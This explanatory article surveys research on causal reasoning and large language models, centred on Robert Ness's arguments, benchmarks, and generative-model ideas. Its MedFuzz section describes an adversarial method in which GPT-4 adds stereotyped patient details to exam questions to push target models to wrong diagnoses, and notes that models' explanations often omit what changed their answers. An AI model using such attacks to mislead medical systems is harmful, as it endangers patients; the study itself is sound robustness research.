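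Choosing features is only one use of a causal model. A rule that allowed only causes as features would discard the symptom in the hospital example, even though the symptom is useful and the causal model shows how to correct for a new prevalence. Medical researchers have tried both approaches, and the *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability* (2024) describes one method that keeps only causes of the outcome and another that can also keep its effects. Nastl and Hardt's results are strong evidence against the causes-only rule for ordinary tabular data, but they are much less informative about repairing a causal model after a known change, which their main comparison did not test.

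### Stronger claims than Ness's

Elias Bareinboim, who helped prove the causal hierarchy theorem, gives causality a larger role than Ness does. In the abstract of a 2025 talk, listed on AUAI's *Keynote Speakers* page, he calls its role in building intelligent systems "central" and includes generalising across changing conditions among five core capabilities that people should expect from such systems. According to his biography there, he considers the causal approach "essential for achieving more general forms of AI". Ness told the Causal Bandits Podcast that an artificial general intelligence would be able to reason about cause and effect, but accepted that non-causal methods solve many practical problems.

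Fokoué (2026), in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence*, goes further, calling causal grounding "mathematically necessary" for generalising beyond the training distribution and saying that larger models and more data will not fix the problem. According to the paper's central theorem, any predictor that uses "spurious" features will fail in some environment. But Fokoué defines spurious features as those whose relationship with the outcome changes between environments, so the theorem largely follows from the definition. The proof also treats every stable feature as causal, but a symptom can have the same relationship with an illness at many hospitals without causing it.

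Fokoué's evidence comes from simulations. In one of them, a standard predictor's error was about 18 times larger in the new environment than in training, while a causally adjusted predictor's error hardly changed. Fokoué had programmed the misleading correlation to reverse completely between the two environments. Ness says researchers should follow toy examples of this kind with a practical case.

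## How large language models changed Ness's argument

In 2020, Ness was teaching people to build causal models themselves. By 2023, he was also asking whether LLMs could answer causal questions and how causal structure could improve generative AI. He has held throughout that causal conclusions need causal assumptions as well as data, but LLMs changed where those assumptions might come from. In his early course the analyst supplied them, but an LLM can draw on its training text, and nobody may be able to tell which assumptions it used.

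In February 2023, Ness talked to TWIML about what causality could do for LLMs, including those behind ChatGPT and Microsoft's new Bing search. When he returned in July, the topic had changed to whether GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were good at causal reasoning.

### Judging causes from names

In between, Emre Kıcıman, Ness, Amit Sharma and Chenhao Tan released *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models: Opening a New Frontier for Causality* (2023). In one task, the model had to say which of two variables, if either, causes the other. González and Nori (2024) summarize the results in *Does Reasoning Emerge?*, writing that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 beat existing algorithms on several benchmarks. They add that LLMs also fail in unpredictable ways.

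The LLMs and the older algorithms used different evidence. *Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of altitude and temperature. A causal discovery algorithm looks for statistical clues in measurements from many places. The correlation can't show which variable is the cause, so the algorithm needs a further assumption, for instance about the shape of the random errors. An LLM receives only the words "altitude" and "temperature", and it has probably read that air gets colder higher up. Ness told SuperDataScience that the LLM was acting as a "causal knowledge base".

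If someone renamed the two variables V1 and V2, the algorithm would give the same answer, but the LLM would have no basis for an answer. A widely repeated myth could mislead the LLM without affecting the algorithm. People had already worked out many of the answers and written them down, so the LLMs' success doesn't show that correlations are enough.

LLMs may even have memorized the benchmarks. Sharma later helped test this in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave LLMs such as GPT-4 only the name of a standard dataset and asked for its variables. The list was perfect for three of the six datasets, but the same test produced no correct variables for four causal graphs that experts had published more recently.

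Accuracy was also lower on the new graphs. The researchers measured it with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong arrows and missing ones. One LLM method scored 0.93 on an old graph about lung disease but 0.54 on a new one about Alzheimer's disease. Using the LLM's graph as a starting point for a data-driven algorithm raised the Alzheimer's score to 0.67. Some of the gap may exist because the Alzheimer's graph was harder to reproduce, since the five experts behind it often disagreed. These results show that a high score on an old benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning, but they don't show that GPT-4 had memorised the pairs of variables in the earlier task, which these tests didn't cover.

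*Using GPT-4 to guide causal machine learning* (Constantinou, 2024) also found that pairing GPT-4 with algorithms that learn causal graphs from data brought the algorithms' graphs closer to those of experts. People who answered a questionnaire rated GPT-4's own graphs slightly above the experts' and far above those the algorithms had learned from data alone, which often violated common sense.

### Where the assumptions could be

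In November 2023, Ness used the causal hierarchy to ask when anyone could rely on an LLM's counterfactual answers. He gave Causal Bandits Podcast an argument in four steps:

1. Reliable answers to counterfactual questions require level-three assumptions, such as a structural causal model.
2. If an LLM gives reliable answers, those assumptions must be somewhere: in its training data, its architecture, its learned parameters or the prompt.
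3. They are not in the training data, judging by what is known about how developers train these models.
4. If they are in the prompt, we know they are there. If they are in the architecture or the parameters, we don't, so we can't prove or ensure that the answers are reliable.

The first step follows from the causal hierarchy theorem for questions that lower-level data can't answer, such as whether a vaccine would have saved a particular patient. The step doesn't apply to the exceptional systems in which experiments also answer the counterfactual questions. An LLM could also be right about one system by luck, so "reliable" has to mean right across many systems.

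The third step is the weakest. Zečević and colleagues point out a "loop hole" in the theorem, because text can state causal assumptions outright. An encyclopaedia article may say that altitude affects temperature, and a pharmacology textbook may describe how a drug works. Such sentences are ordinary data for a language model. Ness also leaves open the possibility that the learned parameters contain causal assumptions, which would be hard to explain if the training data contained none. Ness could more defensibly argue that the training data contain many causal claims, some of them false, and that nobody has checked whether they include the ones a given question needs.

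Researchers have since begun to train LLMs on complete causal models. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) had LLMs write structural causal models as Python programs, adding one variable at a time. Running a program gives the right answer to any question about an intervention or a counterfactual, and each answer becomes a training example. Many of the variables had meaningless four-letter names, so the LLM couldn't answer from memory. Training on these programs improved the LLMs' answers about medical systems they had not seen and about systems described in ordinary language.

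However, the prompts in these experiments included the causal model. The training taught LLMs how to reason from causal assumptions, but not which assumptions are true. An LLM needs to know both to answer a question about a real patient.

People can read a prompt, as stated in the fourth step, but it only shows them which assumptions were available to the LLM. The LLM's output may not reflect those assumptions, or may combine them with others from its training. People could also inspect other parts of an LLM. In July 2023, Ness told TWIML that researchers need access to an LLM's weights, training data and architecture to answer some of these questions. He was also looking for a way to put causal assumptions into the architecture, where an engineer could check them.

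### Can testing replace proof?

Engineers rely on many systems they have tested but can't prove correct, and they can test an LLM's counterfactual answers when they know the correct ones. González and Nori, who also work at Microsoft Research, did this with arithmetic. They told an LLM to suppose that a number was divisible by 3 and asked whether it would then be divisible by 6. GPT-3.5 made almost no mistakes when asked directly whether numbers were divisible by 6, but was wrong more than 25% of the time on the counterfactual version. GPT-4's error rate stayed low.

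They also calculated two probabilities for the numbers from 1 to 400:

| | Correct value | From GPT-4's answers |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity: a number divisible by 6 would not have been, had it not been divisible by 3 | 1 | 0.984 |
| Sufficiency: a number divisible by neither 3 nor 6 would have been divisible by 6, had it been divisible by 3 | 0.50 | 0.505 |

Testing can show that an LLM is reliable on a given kind of question, even if nobody knows where its assumptions are. So Ness's argument is too strong if it means that reliability always requires proof. But such testing requires known answers, and nobody knows what would have happened to an individual patient under a different treatment. An engineer would have to test the LLM on simulated patients, then argue that real patients are similar enough, which is itself a causal assumption.

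Even if Ness could prove that an LLM's answers follow from the causal graph in its architecture, those answers could still be wrong if the graph were wrong. But the proof would cover every question the graph can answer, including questions nobody thought to test.

### LLMs as assistants to analysts

One of Ness's two programmes uses LLMs to help with ordinary causal analysis. In the last chapter of his book, an analyst asks an LLM to propose a causal graph, then to write code for it in DoWhy. If the code has a bug, the analyst pastes in the error and asks for a fix. After a data breach, the analyst could give an LLM the network logs and ask what happened, or could ask it to pick out the key variables and write code for a root-cause algorithm, which would produce variables and code the analyst can check.

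LLMs can also turn everyday questions into formal ones. Ness asked one his question about the Netflix promotion, and it did a "pretty good job" of stating the question as a probability of necessity. He then asked how to estimate that probability from data. The answer was wrong "in a very subtle way" because it was right only under certain very strong assumptions, which the LLM didn't mention. Ness said that anyone who used the answer could have got into trouble.

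Ness didn't name the assumptions, but a standard formula shows how easily this can happen. If x means seeing the promotion, x′ not seeing it and y watching the show, then

probability of necessity = [P(y) − P(y | do(x′))] / P(x, y)

In the earlier Netflix example, 25% of all customers watched, 20% would have watched if nobody had seen the promotion, and 15% both saw it and watched. The formula gives 5/15, or one third. But this is correct only if the promotion never discourages anyone from watching. That condition doesn't appear in the formula, and the code would run without an error even if it were false.

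### Causal structure inside generative models

Ness told SuperDataScience that, as a researcher, he is more interested in how causality could make "even cooler generative AI". He wants to improve reliability, but also to give writers and artists control through "knobs" that match how they think about their work.

Ness imagines a film company whose scripts all have three acts. Act one affects act two, and both affect act three. His notebook includes a simple model trained on this structure, which could generate third acts that weren't in its training data. If a writer changed act two, such a model should keep act one and produce a new ending. The benefit depends on whether the causal graph fits. Some writers choose the ending first and then write an opening that leads to it, so its arrows describe events in the story better than how the script was written.

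Someone who likes a generated picture may want the same picture with red glasses instead of blue. This is a counterfactual request, and only the glasses and anything they affect should change. In Ness's example, replacing a baseball cap with a pirate hat shouldn't move the ears. In 2023 he found that image generators often changed other things too. A solution would need causal representation learning, which tries to find variables inside a model that correspond to real causes, such as the hat, instead of to pixels. Ness said anyone who really solved this problem would get into the history books.

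By 2025, Ness was working on models that learn a game's mechanics as well as its appearance. A model could produce convincing pictures of Minecraft without learning what happens when a player breaks a block. If it learned the rules, it might create new environments that obey them. Ness also hopes to combine the mechanics of two games into a third.

Ness also has a practical reason for adding structure. In 2023 he argued that developers were putting too much emphasis on ever larger datasets, and he wanted to see how far models could improve if the amount of data stayed fixed. His example was code. Developers mostly trained models on separate files, although a project also has a history of changes, notes explaining them, and a program whose inputs and outputs can be recorded. The summary of his 2025 interview with Learning Bayesian Statistics states the general idea as "inductive biases in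 AI should match key mechanisms". These examples illustrate what causal structure might make possible, without showing that it works better than training a larger model on more data.

### MedFuzz

Ness also studied whether LLMs' test scores hold up when conditions change. *MedFuzz* (Ness, Matton and colleagues, 2024) used 1,181 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on the US medical licensing exam. The exam's writers must not use details about a patient to tempt candidates into relying on stereotypes, but doctors routinely see such details and might type them into an LLM.

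The researchers used GPT-4 as an attacker, which added details to a question to encourage a wrong answer without changing the right one. A second LLM, the target, answered each new version with no memory of earlier ones. If the target was still right, the attacker analyzed its reasoning and confidence and tried again, up to five times. The team ran the procedure five times.

In one question, a six-year-old boy had sickle cell disease. The attacker added that his family was poor, used herbal remedies and came from a region where another blood disorder, HbC, was more common. The target switched its answer to HbC.

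A post about the study, Microsoft Research's *MedFuzz*, gives the accuracy of seven models from 2024 or earlier:

| Target | Original questions | After four attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 87.4% | 62.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.3% | 66.2% |
| OpenBioLLM-70B | 77.9% | 48.4% |
| BioMistral-7B | 73.1% | 54.4% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 64.2% | 33.0% |
| Medllama3-v20 | 59.0% | 28.8% |
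| Meditron-70B | 47.7% | 13.4% |

The paper describes GPT-4 and Claude as still comparable to people after the attacks, but both scored more than ten percentage points below the 76.6% that people averaged on unaltered exams.

The attacker chose details to cause errors and stopped as soon as it succeeded, so the drops don't measure how often these LLMs would have made mistakes in a clinic. A target LLM with low confidence in its answer might also have switched by chance. To check for this, the researchers took a few successful attacks and replaced the added details with harmless ones of the same length and grammar. The sickle cell attack had a larger effect than all 30 of its replacements, but the results for the other attacks they tested could more easily have been due to chance. Some of the added details were also medically relevant, not just stereotypes, since a family's region of origin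 affects the risk of HbC.

The study followed the logic of an experiment, changing one feature of the question while keeping the right answer fixed, though it didn't use a causal graph. It also showed why asking an LLM for its reasons may not reveal its assumptions. When an attack changed GPT-3.5's or GPT-4's answer, the explanation left out at least one of the added details in most cases, and all of them in 10–20%.

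### Causal parrots and current models

Zečević and colleagues argue that LLMs "cannot be causal". They suggest that an LLM that answers a causal question correctly is reciting facts from its training text. In their view, learning from physical measurements can amount to understanding, but reading about those measurements in an article does not.

One reply is that recitation can be useful. Srivastava and colleagues note that most scientific studies mix familiar variables with new ones, so an LLM that only remembers the familiar relationships could still save a scientist time. People also get most of their causal knowledge from others. Evidence that LLMs can reason about systems they have never read about would be a stronger reply, because it would challenge the claim that they only recite.

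In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) compared four LLMs with 48 people. They described two independent causes of one effect, such as two things that increase social mobility, and reversed some of the relationships in different versions to make general knowledge less useful. If the effect has occurred and you learn that one cause was present, the other becomes less likely. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus showed this pattern more strongly than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro showed the opposite pattern. The LLMs still seemed to rely on knowledge of the subject more than people did.

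The best recent evidence comes from *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), which tested LLMs as agents that could run experiments on simulated systems. In one part, the agents had to answer specific causal questions or choose an action that met stated conditions. With the best of three set-ups, Claude Opus 5.5 got 94% right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 90%.

In the harder part, the agent had 15 experiments to find out which of about 25 controls would fix a malfunctioning system, such as a greenhouse or a data centre. The researchers assigned the controls' causal roles at random, so the agent couldn't succeed by relying on what it already knew about such systems. To pass, it had to recover at least 90% of the best possible improvement and give a mostly correct account of the causes.

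| Agent | Found a working fix and explained it |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 43% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 17% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and all open-weight models | under 4% |

These successes are hard to reconcile with the claim that LLMs only recite, because the agents learned about each system from measurements, which is what Zečević and colleagues ask for. But the agents did not do especially well. GPT-6 Astra found a working fix in 53% of systems, compared with 51% for a simple script that tested the controls most correlated with the outcome. No model fixed more than 6% of the systems with two independent faults. Some of the difficulty came from the test's rules, which let agents see only their latest result and their own notes. When the researchers showed GPT-6 Astra its full history, its pass rate rose from 41% to 56%.

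Open-ended counterfactuals are harder to grade. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) asked six LLMs 220 questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. GPT-5.5 scored highest with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1. Another LLM, GPT-5.4, graded whether each explanation was coherent and covered the important mechanisms, so the scores measure the quality of the explanations, not how often the LLMs were right. The survey *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* (2026) says that researchers have concentrated on causal relations in language and should pay more attention to interventions and counterfactuals.

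The repair tests also support Ness's concession that a system can often choose the right action without getting the causal details right. Only 55% of the agents' working fixes came with a correct explanation of why they worked.
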